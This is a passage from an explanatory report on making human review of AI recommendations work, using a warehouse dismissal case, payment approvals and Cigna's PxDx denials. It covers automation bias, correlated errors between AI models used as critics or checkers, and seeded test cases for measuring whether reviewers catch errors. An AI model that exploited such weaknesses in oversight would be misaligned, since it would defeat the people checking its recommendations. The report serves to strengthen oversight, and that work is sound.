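| 09:14 to 09:52 | 38 | Scanner offline | 22 |
| 11:05 to 11:49 | 44 | Scanner offline | 27 |
| 14:20 to 15:01 | 41 | Scanner offline, then replaced | 24 |
| 16:10 to 16:19 | 9 | Scanner working | 0 |
| Total | 132 | | |

A reviewer with only the score sees just the first two columns. He correctly adds up the gaps to get 132, confirms that this is more than 120 and approves her dismissal.

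A reviewer with independent records also opens the equipment log, which the IT department keeps. The log shows that the picker could not scan, but she might still have been idle. The reviewer therefore checks the conveyor records and finds that boxes kept leaving an aisle where nobody else was working. The picker says by phone that she wrote the item codes on paper while the scanner was frozen, and that she went to the restroom at ten past four. The shift leader remembers giving her a new scanner at about three.

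Without the first three gaps, nine idle minutes remain, below the 30 that bring a first warning. The reviewer rejects the recommendation and looks up who else used that scanner. A colleague who had it on Monday received a written warning for 51 idle minutes. The employer should now reopen that case.

Better records don't always favour the worker. If the scanner had failed only during the third gap, 91 minutes would remain and she would get a final warning. If it had worked all day and no boxes had left her aisle, all 132 minutes would remain.

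### Who reviews, and what they see

A reviewer who has worked in a warehouse is more likely to suspect a scanner error. The legal tests of authority and competence also support choosing reviewers with relevant experience. Gaube and colleagues add that an organisation must explicitly assign people to oversight and train them for it. Otherwise, oversight tends to become an extra task for a manager with other targets.

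Expertise only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong AI recommendations. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors went along with wrong AI labels 66% of the time, compared with about 76% for members of the public. Experts may do better if they know how the particular system fails. X0PA, the recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, trains its users to expect poor assessments of people with unusual career paths. A warehouse could give its reviewers a list of situations in which its system is likely to be wrong, starting with frozen scanners and benches that handle bulky goods.

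The next choice is what to show the reviewer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, and the researchers showed different groups of people different parts of this work. They focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident.

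People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64% of the time, about the same as the 62% without help. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. For the picker's file, this suggests showing the reviewer the scan log, the equipment log and the conveyor counts, and leaving out the recommendation at first.

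An AI verdict can still be useful if the reviewer can check it quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Los Angeles debt cases that creditors win because the defendant never responds. Before granting such a judgment, the court must check the creditor's paperwork, which averages about 55 pages. Sixty-six law students reviewed these files, half of them with an AI assistant that marked whether each legal requirement was met and linked to the exact quotation or table.

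The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement and about a quarter faster. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them. This result looks better than the one from the experiment in which doctors deferred to an assistant that cited sources, probably because the students' questions were easier to settle. A student can confirm the date of a last payment in seconds by reading the line in the file, whereas a medical source may be accurate and still not support the diagnosis.

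Written commentary by the AI is a weaker substitute for such links. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a language model's analysis to an AI recommendation did not significantly change people's accuracy or how much they relied on the recommendation.

The best display may also change as reviewers gain experience. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of people, their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer helped them, and the full display with the verdict and the AI's confidence made them less accurate. An employer should test its screen again after reviewers have practiced for a few months.

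### Judging before seeing the recommendation

If reviewers have to see the AI's recommendation, they can form their own judgment first, so that the recommendation is less likely to anchor them.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on this. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one lower in them. A simulated AI made suggestions and picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two versions of the task.

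In the ordinary versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Three other versions used *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts people so that they think for themselves. In one, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it.

| Found the ingredient highest in carbohydrates | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
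|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people who saw no suggestion did much better still. It did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Since one meal in four had a wrong suggestion, the averages imply that people with cognitive forcing did somewhat worse when the AI was right, with roughly 67% correct compared with 72%. That difference could be chance. If it is real, it matters more as the software improves. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong, cognitive forcing would add about one percentage point to overall accuracy by catching errors, but subtract almost five by leading people to reject correct recommendations. An employer would then want it only if a wrongful dismissal did at least five times as much harm as wrongly keeping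 a worker.

Participants also found the forcing versions more complex. The more they liked and trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so an organisation that lets its reviewers vote on which version to use may end up with the one that protects least against AI errors. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, only people who enjoy demanding thought clearly benefited from cognitive forcing when the AI was wrong.

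The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait. Later experiments directly tested the order of judgement and advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people in Spain judged defendants from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI that was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before giving their own judgement.

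Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned trainee teachers in China to judge classroom situations before or after reading AI advice. Half of the advice was misleading, and both groups gave their final answers after reading it. When the advice was misleading, those who had judged first had almost twice the odds of getting the final answer right. For example, if 40% of those who read the advice first were right, about 56% of those who judged first would be. When the advice was good, those who judged first did slightly worse. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real loss of accuracy.

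Reviewers should record how confident they are in their first judgement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small experiment with 27 people. When participants' first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. A reviewer who was sure and then switched has probably either found something new or given in to the AI, so those cases are worth checking again.

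#### When the queue gives the answer away

This method is hard to use in practice for dismissals. If the queue contains only workers the software recommended dismissing, the reviewer knows the recommendation before opening the file. The employer could add files of workers the software did not flag, but it would need a great many to keep the reviewer from guessing the recommendation, and each takes as long to review as a flagged worker's file.

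It is better to ask the reviewer about facts before asking about the outcome. To answer "How many minutes was this worker away from her work on Tuesday?", the reviewer has to look for the answer, even if they already know why the file is under review. After the reviewer enters 9, the system shows the software's figure of 132.

Some evidence supports breaking the question up like this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 61% of the time when that suggestion was wrong. The paper did not find the same over-reliance when people worked on smaller parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers.

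For a payment, the approver can read the contract and type in the amount and the account before the agent's proposal appears. The Citigroup approvers who thought they were sending $7.8 million could have typed that figure, and the system could have compared it with the roughly $900 million the bank was about to send.

### Reasons for agreeing

Many review screens have a button to accept the recommendation and another to change it. Agudo and colleagues object that officials using such screens never state a view of their own. Their example is RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rated high risk went on to reoffend. These figures don't show how many errors the officials let through, because many of the agreements may have been about low-risk prisoners. The officials probably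 didn't know the 18% figure, since the system does not display it.

If only an override requires an explanation, approving is the quickest way to finish a file. IMDA suggests that for high-risk actions, organisations can require a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects. Requiring one for both decisions removes this advantage of approving. The evidence for the requirement is indirect. Judging first improved both the plans and the rationales that Yan's participants chose, but every group had to choose a rationale, so the experiment did not test the effect of requiring one.

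A reason is useful only if it refers to something the reviewer checked. "Score confirmed" would fit any file, and a language model can produce a more polished version in a second. A reviewer has to open the conveyor record to write "The conveyor carried no boxes from her aisle between 09:14 and 09:52", and a second person can verify it. If each such reason takes two minutes to write, 400 files a week will take about 13 hours.

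### The worker's own account

The records accounted for the picker's first three gaps, but only she could explain how she had kept working without a scanner and why she stopped at ten past four. Her remark about the frozen scanner would also have pointed the reviewer to the equipment log if the reviewer had not thought of opening it.

An employer can't rely on workers to come forward on their own. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt-collection cases respond. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments there and found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented judgment, and that in another 10% the court should have awarded less. Some of these defendants could probably have pointed out the problem, though the audit can't show how many. Workers facing dismissal have more reason to reply than people who have given up on a debt, but some will be ill, afraid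 or unable to understand the letter.

The reviewer should therefore call the worker with the list of gaps before forming a judgement. "What happened between 09:14 and 09:52?" is much easier to answer than "Why were you idle for 132 minutes?", which assumes that she was idle. If she can't be reached, the reviewer should look harder at the other records rather than treat her silence as an admission of guilt, as Michigan's fraud system did.

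### Five reviewers or two

Such a review might take 25 minutes: eight to read the records, ten for the call, three to write down a first judgement and compare it with the recommendation, and four to write the reasons. If a company's software flags 400 cases a week, reviewing them would take about 167 hours. The company would need about five reviewers working 35 hours a week on nothing else, and a sixth to cover holidays and training.

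If the company employs two reviewers, they have 70 hours, or 10.5 minutes a case. The call alone would take almost all of that time, so they would probably stop making calls and go back to checking the score.

The Los Angeles court shows how a careful procedure can fail under such pressure. Its staff review as many as 30,000 of these debt cases a year and have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in each. Worledge and colleagues audited a random sample of 92 requests for compliance with some of these requirements. The court had rejected none of the requests on the audited requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

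The law students who worked without AI had up to ten minutes a case and an explicit checklist. They rejected eight of the 11 files with defects of this kind, but also about 18% of the valid ones. The comparison with the court's staff is rough, because the students knew they were in a study and may have looked for reasons to object. It still suggests that people with more time and a checklist find defects that the staff miss, but also make more false overrides.

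A company that can afford only two reviewers can give 168 cases a week the full 25 minutes. The other 232 should wait, and because nothing happens to a worker while her case is on hold, the growing backlog is mainly the company's problem. The company can hire more reviewers or set the software to flag fewer people. A backlog of payments also hurts suppliers, so the company has to decide sooner.

### Powers, disputes and protection

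Besides approving or rejecting a recommendation, the reviewer should be able to choose a milder action, ask for missing records and reopen earlier warnings. Otherwise, the reviewer has no good option when the right answer is a final warning. IMDA similarly suggests that a person may need to edit an AI agent's complex proposals before approving them. The reviewer also needs the authority to cancel a dismissal, because these other powers are of little use if only head office can do that.

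The system also needs a rule for what happens when a reviewer runs out of time. In the experiment with law students, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied after ten minutes. That was reasonable for keeping an experiment moving, but a company that copied that rule would dismiss people because a reviewer was slow.

When the reviewer's finding differs from the software's, a second person can decide the case. That person should get the records and the worker's account, but neither earlier finding. If 15% of the 400 cases need a second review, those reviews take 25 hours a week. The company should also send the second person some cases where the reviewer agreed with the software, because if only overrides get a second review, reviewers will learn that agreeing avoids trouble.

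Reviewers who often disagree with the AI also need protection from their own managers. The EU bars platforms from punishing oversight staff for doing their job, and other employers can adopt the same rule voluntarily. They can also have reviewers report to someone other than the warehouse manager, whose figures suffer when a reviewer keeps a slow worker, and judge reviewers on the quality of their files rather than on how many recommendations they approve.

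There is little evidence that protecting reviewers who disagree with the AI changes their decisions. The closest comes from *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which attributes over-reliance on AI partly to misaligned incentives and found that changing the incentives significantly reduced it. Experimental payments differ greatly from a reviewer's fear of annoying a boss, but both concern what people expect to happen to them when they disagree.

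### A second human reviewer

Companies often respond to a bad error by adding another approver. As with dual authorisation of payments, this helps much less if both people miss the same cases. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for AI systems that write and test software, and it works equally well for two reviewers:

chance that both miss an error = (first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate) + covariance

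The covariance is zero if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and grows when the same cases are hard for both. In the earlier dismissal example, 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and a reviewer missed half of them. If a second reviewer is equally good and the covariance is zero, the two together miss 25% of the errors, and the number of workers wrongly dismissed falls from 25 to 12 or 13.

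But suppose that 20 of the 50 errors come from broken scanners, which nobody can see in the file. Each reviewer catches 25 of the other 30. Both then miss all 20 scanner cases and, on average, about one of the rest, so 21 workers lose their jobs and the second reviewer has saved only four. Adding the equipment log to the file would do far more. If it made scanner faults as easy to catch as the other errors, a single reviewer would miss only eight. **One reviewer with the right records can do better than two without them.**

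A second reviewer also adds false overrides if either person can block a dismissal. If each wrongly blocks 3% of correct recommendations and their mistakes are independent, together they would block 56 of the 950 correct recommendations, about twice as many as one reviewer would. Unless the company hires more staff, each reviewer also has half as much time per case. Two full reviews of each of 400 cases a week would need between nine and ten people.

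Combining separate opinions can improve accuracy. When Jain and colleagues took the majority view of several people who had each checked a sentence alone, accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75% to 81%. But they had between five and six opinions per sentence, and the company in the example would need about 24 reviewers to give every case five full reviews.

The reviewers also have to form their opinions independently. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, or both read the same AI summary, they are more likely to make the same mistake. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a small example. Four people who rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove much, but a company that saw their scores might easily mistake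 the agreement for accuracy.

### A second AI model as critic

A company could ask a second AI model to criticise the first model's recommendation, then show the criticism to the human reviewer. A second model costs much less than another reviewer and can read every file. However, recent research gives several reasons to expect a smaller benefit than having two models would suggest.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. They also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task closer to judging workers. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65. On the multiple-choice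 questions, models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A company that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as two independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent votes, depending on the data. The models were from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are more accurate, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that the newer models' remaining errors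 overlap less.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found more benefit. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, probably written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, the most of any pair in this comparison. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than Opus checking its own work.

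More rounds of checking cannot fix errors that the checker cannot recognise. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a ceiling on reliability from the share of such errors. If the software recommends 1,000 dismissals, 50 of them wrong, and the AI checker can never recognise 30% of the errors, 15 workers are wrongly dismissed however many times it checks. Even if it catches the other 35 errors, about 1.6% of the approved dismissals are wrong.

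A critic that reads only the picker's scan log would also find 132 idle minutes. It would be more useful if it could read the equipment log and the conveyor counts, and were told to list every record that conflicts with the recommendation. Based on Jain and colleagues' results, the reviewer should see the conflicting records but not the critic's verdict.

The company doesn't need a second model to catch known faults. Ghanem notes that fixed-rule checks can restore independence for the kinds of error they cover. A few lines of code could subtract any gap during which a worker's scanner was offline, which would have kept the picker off the list. The code would also excuse someone who was idle while the scanner was down, but most employers could accept that error. The reviewers would then have more time for faults that no rule covers yet.

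## Testing whether review catches errors

An employer can give its reviewers good records, enough time and real authority and still not know how many errors they catch. It will already have the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers override, but very different situations can produce the same rate.

| Situation | Share of recommendations that are wrong | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Errors let through per 1,000 |
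|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent AI, careful reviewers | 0.5% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1 |
| Poor AI, almost no review | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0.5% | 95 |
| Very poor AI, good reviewers | 20% | 70% | 1% | 15% | 60 |
| Good AI, poor reviewers | 2% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 14 |

The override rate becomes useful once the company knows how often the software is wrong. If 4% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 1%, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. If 2% are wrong and reviewers override 8%, at least 6% of all recommendations are correct but overridden.

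The company has to measure the software's error rate without relying on its reviewers' decisions. It can draw a random sample of recommendations before anyone reviews them and have experienced people investigate each one using every available record.

When the software is good, a careful reviewer can go many cases without overriding it. If 0.5% of recommendations are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of finding nothing to override in 100 cases. After 1,000 cases that chance is below 1%. Ghanem writes that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing", which is a fair criticism after 1,000 such cases but premature after 100.

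### Planting errors in the queue

A company can test whether reviewers notice errors by placing *seeded cases*, which contain known errors, among real ones. Ghanem recommends tracking the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend the same measure to detect "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer formally exists but has no practical capacity to judge independently. Neither paper reports a trial of this method.

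The best seeded cases copy errors that have happened before. In the warehouse, an internal auditor could take an old file, change the name and dates, delete 50 minutes of scans and mark the scanner as offline in the equipment log. The conveyor records must still show boxes leaving the aisle, or a careful reviewer would reach the wrong answer. The auditor then runs the altered data through a copy of the software so the recommendation has its usual score and wording. For a payment, the auditor might take a real invoice and change only the bank account.

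Some of the constructed files should contain no error, which Ghanem also recommends. Otherwise reviewers could learn that any file with an unfamiliar name is a test and reject it. The constructed files should enter the queue at random times, and the reviewers' managers should not know which files are tests.

A planted error that the reviewer misses must not take effect. The payment system can keep a hidden list of planted cases and block those payments whatever the reviewer decides. The bank account in a planted case should also belong to the company, in case the block fails. A planted dismissal file should describe an invented worker. If reviewers normally phone the worker, the number in the file can connect to a member of the audit team, who gives the explanation a real worker would have given.

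The auditor should count an error as caught only if the reviewer overrode the recommendation for the right reason. For example, if a recommendation relies on data from a broken scanner, a reviewer who rejects it because a form is missing has not caught the error. The auditor should then tell the reviewer the correct answer, because people who review dismissals rarely learn of their mistakes any other way.

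### What airports have learned

Airports have tested baggage screeners like this for more than two decades. Software called *threat image projection* adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners see a message that the threat was false if they raise the alarm, or that they missed it if they don't.

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used four months of such results to study working conditions. Screeners detected fewer false threats during long shifts with many bags, which an airport could not have discovered by only counting alarms. The decline appeared within the first ten minutes of those shifts.

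Scores for individual screeners are less reliable. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) advised pooling results to get a large enough sample and using a large library of images, because some objects and viewing angles are much harder than others. A screener with a low score may have had difficult images.

The tests can also disrupt the work. US authorities switched the system off after the September 2001 attacks because they feared screeners would mistake false threats for real ones and cause delays and panic. They brought it back about two years later.

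Projected images do not test body scanners or searches, so good results on them do not show that the whole checkpoint works. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators, who had to get past those as well, had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A finance department could run a similar test by hiring someone to phone, pose as a supplier and ask for new bank details.

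### From 42 out of 60 to a catch rate

Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 60 seeded errors, or 70%. Another 60 errors of the same difficulty would probably give a slightly different result. A 95% interval shows how far luck could have moved the figure. Wilson's method works well for samples of this size. With *p* = 0.7, *n* = 60 and *z* = 1.96, it gives:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.688

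half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.113

The interval therefore runs from about 57% to 80%. That is precise enough for some decisions. In the earlier payment example, any catch rate in this range would put the threshold for review between roughly $13,000 and $18,000. The company would need about four times as many cases to halve the width of the interval.

The 60-case test is much too imprecise to rank reviewers. If five people share the cases, each gets 12. The interval runs from 25% to 75% for someone who catches six, and from 55% to 95% for someone who catches ten. These ranges overlap, so the two reviewers could be equally good.

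The interval also assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Ghanem suggests checking this by comparing how often reviewers miss the software's own errors with how often they miss errors seeded independently. If they miss 60% of the real errors in the audit sample and 30% of the seeded ones, the ratio is two. Either the seeded errors are too easy to spot, or the reviewers tend to go wrong on the same cases as the software.

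Seeding also makes errors more common. If 0.5% of payments are wrong, a batch of 400 contains two errors, and adding six seeded ones makes eight. People miss fewer errors when errors are more common, so reviewers may do better while the tests continue. That helps, but the company can't assume the 70% will last if it stops testing.

An employer that dismisses 20 people a year can't hide 60 files with planted errors among its real cases. It could test its reviewers openly on made-up files, though people who know they are being tested will probably try harder.

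### Checking approvals as well as overrides

Seeded errors don't show how often reviewers reject correct recommendations. To estimate this false override rate, a second team can review a sample of decided cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.

Suppose reviewers handled 2,000 recommendations and overrode 100. A second team gets all 100 overrides and a random 200 of the 1,900 approvals, shuffled together. It finds that 60 of the overridden recommendations were correct and that six of the 200 approved ones were wrong. Six in 200 is 3%, which suggests about 57 errors among all 1,900 approvals.

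| | Recommendation was wrong | Recommendation was correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrode it | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Reviewer approved it | about 57 | about 1,843 | 1,900 |
| Total | about 97 | about 1,903 | 2,000 |

The false override rate is 60 out of 1,903, or 3.2%, and the catch rate is 40 out of 97, or 41%. If the second team had looked only at the overrides, it would have learned that most were mistaken but seen none of the 57 errors the reviewers missed.

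The estimate of the false override rate is fairly reliable, but the estimate of the catch rate is not. The sample has only six wrong approvals, so the true number among the 1,900 could plausibly be from 26 to 121, which would put the catch rate from about 60% down to 25%. Seeded cases are better for measuring the catch rate because the company can include as many errors as it needs.

The second team makes mistakes too. If it wrongly faulted 1% of the correct approvals, it would add about 18 false errors to the 57. A third person should therefore examine every case where the two reviews disagree.

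### When no later event settles the answer

Later events usually show whether a payment was right, but nobody can observe how a dismissed picker would have worked over the following year.

An auditor can check whether the worker was idle for 132 minutes and whether the employer's written rule calls for dismissal after that long. Seeded cases should contain only errors about the facts or about what the rule requires. Whether it is fair to dismiss someone with ten good years behind her is a matter of judgement, so the auditor has no correct answer to score the reviewer against.

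For such cases, the employer could ask five experienced people to judge the same file separately. If all five would keep the worker, the employer can reasonably treat the dismissal as wrong. If they split three to two, it should not count either answer against the reviewer.

The employer can also test whether reviewers are consistent without knowing which decisions are correct. It could create pairs of invented files that differ only in the worker's age and send the two files in each pair to different reviewers. If, over a few hundred pairs, reviewers approve 60% of the dismissals for the older workers and 40% for the younger ones, age is wrongly affecting their decisions, even if each decision looks defensible on its own.

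Ghanem points out that checking work against a specification can't reveal an error in the specification. For example, a reviewer might correctly apply a target of 40 parcels an hour to a bench that handles bulky goods, where that target makes no sense. The auditor should report the problem to whoever sets the targets instead of marking the reviewer down.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Review time is much easier to measure than the catch rate, and a very short time is a useful warning. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx flagged treatments that did not match the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said the doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

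At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. Two minutes each would have taken 10,000 hours.

Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could not have caught an error that only the file would reveal. The denials could still have been right if the software matched the codes correctly. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

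Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology that used no algorithms or AI and sped up payments for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said patients had already received their treatment and 94% of the claims were paid automatically. Mismatched claims went to a doctor for individual review, no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't give another. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

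To judge whether the doctors' review catches errors, we would need to know how many proposed denials they stopped and how many of the denials they let through were wrong. Cigna's reply included neither figure. The 94% is not much help, because those claims never reached a doctor. Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference to the doctor's task.

Appeals can't show what share of decisions were wrong, because many people never appeal. ProPublica reported that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which use a different process from PxDx, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment and won about 80% of them, so Cigna reversed about 16% of all refusals. Even if every appeal decision was right, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 16% to 96%, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. For PxDx, Cigna expected only 5%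 of patients to appeal.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and doubted that a doctor could even oversee Cigna's algorithm, PxDx, in 1.2 seconds. At that stage, however, the judge had to assume the patients' account was true. The judge also dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits, and found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six patients.

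By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the timetable proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides would argue until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. The trial date is 30 November 2027. Until then, the court is unlikely to settle what the doctors did.

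Other organisations can use review times without waiting for the outcome. If a dismissal review should include a ten-minute phone call, a review that took 90 seconds can't have included it. Averages can mislead, especially with batches. A reviewer who spends a minute on one claim and no time on the other 49 has the same average as one who spends 1.2 seconds on each. The time spent on each case and the records the reviewer opened are better evidence. A long review is weak evidence of care, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

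### After a bad result

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend using concrete failure thresholds to decide when to stop or roll back a system. The organisation should set these thresholds before it tests, when nobody has a result to defend yet.

Suppose 5% of an employer's software recommendations for dismissal are wrong, and the employer wants no more than ten in every 1,000 recommendations to end in a wrongful dismissal. Its reviewers then have to catch 80% of the errors. If they catch only 42 of 60 errors in a test, then at that rate about 15 in every 1,000 recommendations will end in a wrongful dismissal. Reviewers who usually catch 80% could just about score this low by chance, but the employer should still hold the recommendations while it looks for the cause.

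If reviewers catch most errors in the morning and few in the late afternoon, they probably need fewer cases each. If they miss scanner faults at all hours but catch everything else, the employer should redesign the review, starting by giving reviewers access to the equipment log. The employer should also reopen earlier dismissals where a scanner fault could have gone unnoticed, because the test has shown that reviewers' approval did little to rule out such a fault.

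If neither change raises the catch rate enough, the employer should withdraw the AI system, and should do so sooner if the software is the main problem. With 20% of recommendations wrong, reviewers would have to catch 95% of the errors to meet the same limit, and the reviewers in the 2026 experiments caught fewer than 40%.

The company might instead drop individual approval for small payments it can recover. Ghanem predicts that, at high volumes, auditing a sample of actions within fixed limits catches more errors than approving each one. Nobody has yet tested this prediction directly, and it would be a poor reason to stop reviewing dismissals.

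### Gaming the measures and testing staff fairly

Any of these measures can become misleading once it is a target. A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, so the employer has to measure false overrides as well. If a reviewer must override 5% of recommendations, they can meet the quota by picking at random, which will catch about 5% of the errors.

Speed targets discourage checking because time spent correcting errors lowers a reviewer's measured speed. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported on Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor who reviewed files that nurses had prepared. Day said that her bosses told her to work faster while she was finding errors such as the wrong body part or disease. In one file, a nurse had listed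 a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeded test cases and warn each other. Ghanem advises keeping the cases secret and replacing them regularly. Managers have an incentive to write easy cases, which make their department look good, so someone outside the department should write them.

Testing reviewers with false cases deceives them, though only mildly if they know that such tests happen. The employer should tell reviewers that some files are tests, how often these appear, and what it will do with the results. It should never put a real worker's name on an invented accusation, since a rumour about a dismissal could harm the worker even if the file has no effect. The tests also take time from real cases. Reviewing 60 test files at 25 minutes each takes 25 hours.

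The employer should use the results mainly to judge the process. A score of six out of 12 is too little evidence to justify disciplining a reviewer. If one reviewer seems to miss far more errors than the others, the fair next step is to give them more test cases and ask them how they work.

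## Who answers for an approved decision

Suppose a reviewer had approved the dismissal of the picker with the broken scanner, and the mistake was discovered a month later. The picker would want compensation and an explanation of why she lost her job. Her colleagues would want the software to stop counting the minutes when a scanner is offline. People call all of these accountability, but an employer can provide one without the others. It could explain the 132 minutes without compensating her, or pay her a settlement without changing the software.

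A checkpoint puts someone in a position to give reasons for a decision, but a reviewer who saw only the AI's score can only repeat that score. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), points out that a dismissed worker needs a justification in order to decide whether to accept the decision or how to contest it. It also warns that a person's involvement can make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the explanation is accurate.

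Human review reduces legal liability less than managers might hope. A dismissed worker normally brings her claim against the employer, whoever or whatever recommended the dismissal. Connecticut's SB 5 goes further and, since October 2026, has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Review mainly changes the evidence, which can help either side.

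A checkpoint helps correct the system only if somebody collects the overrides. Ten rejected dismissals that all involve the same scanner model point to a fault that a single case might not reveal. But reviewers seldom have the power to change the software, so they may keep rejecting the same mistake every week.

### Blaming the person who signed

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, but this protects the system at the person's expense.

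Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision between the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain and another ship, in which ten sailors died. The captain had put the destroyer's new navigation system in manual mode because it had proved prone to errors. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The display that showed which station was steering used such small type that neither helmsman noticed the mix-up. The Navy charged the captain with homicide (he later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence), then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

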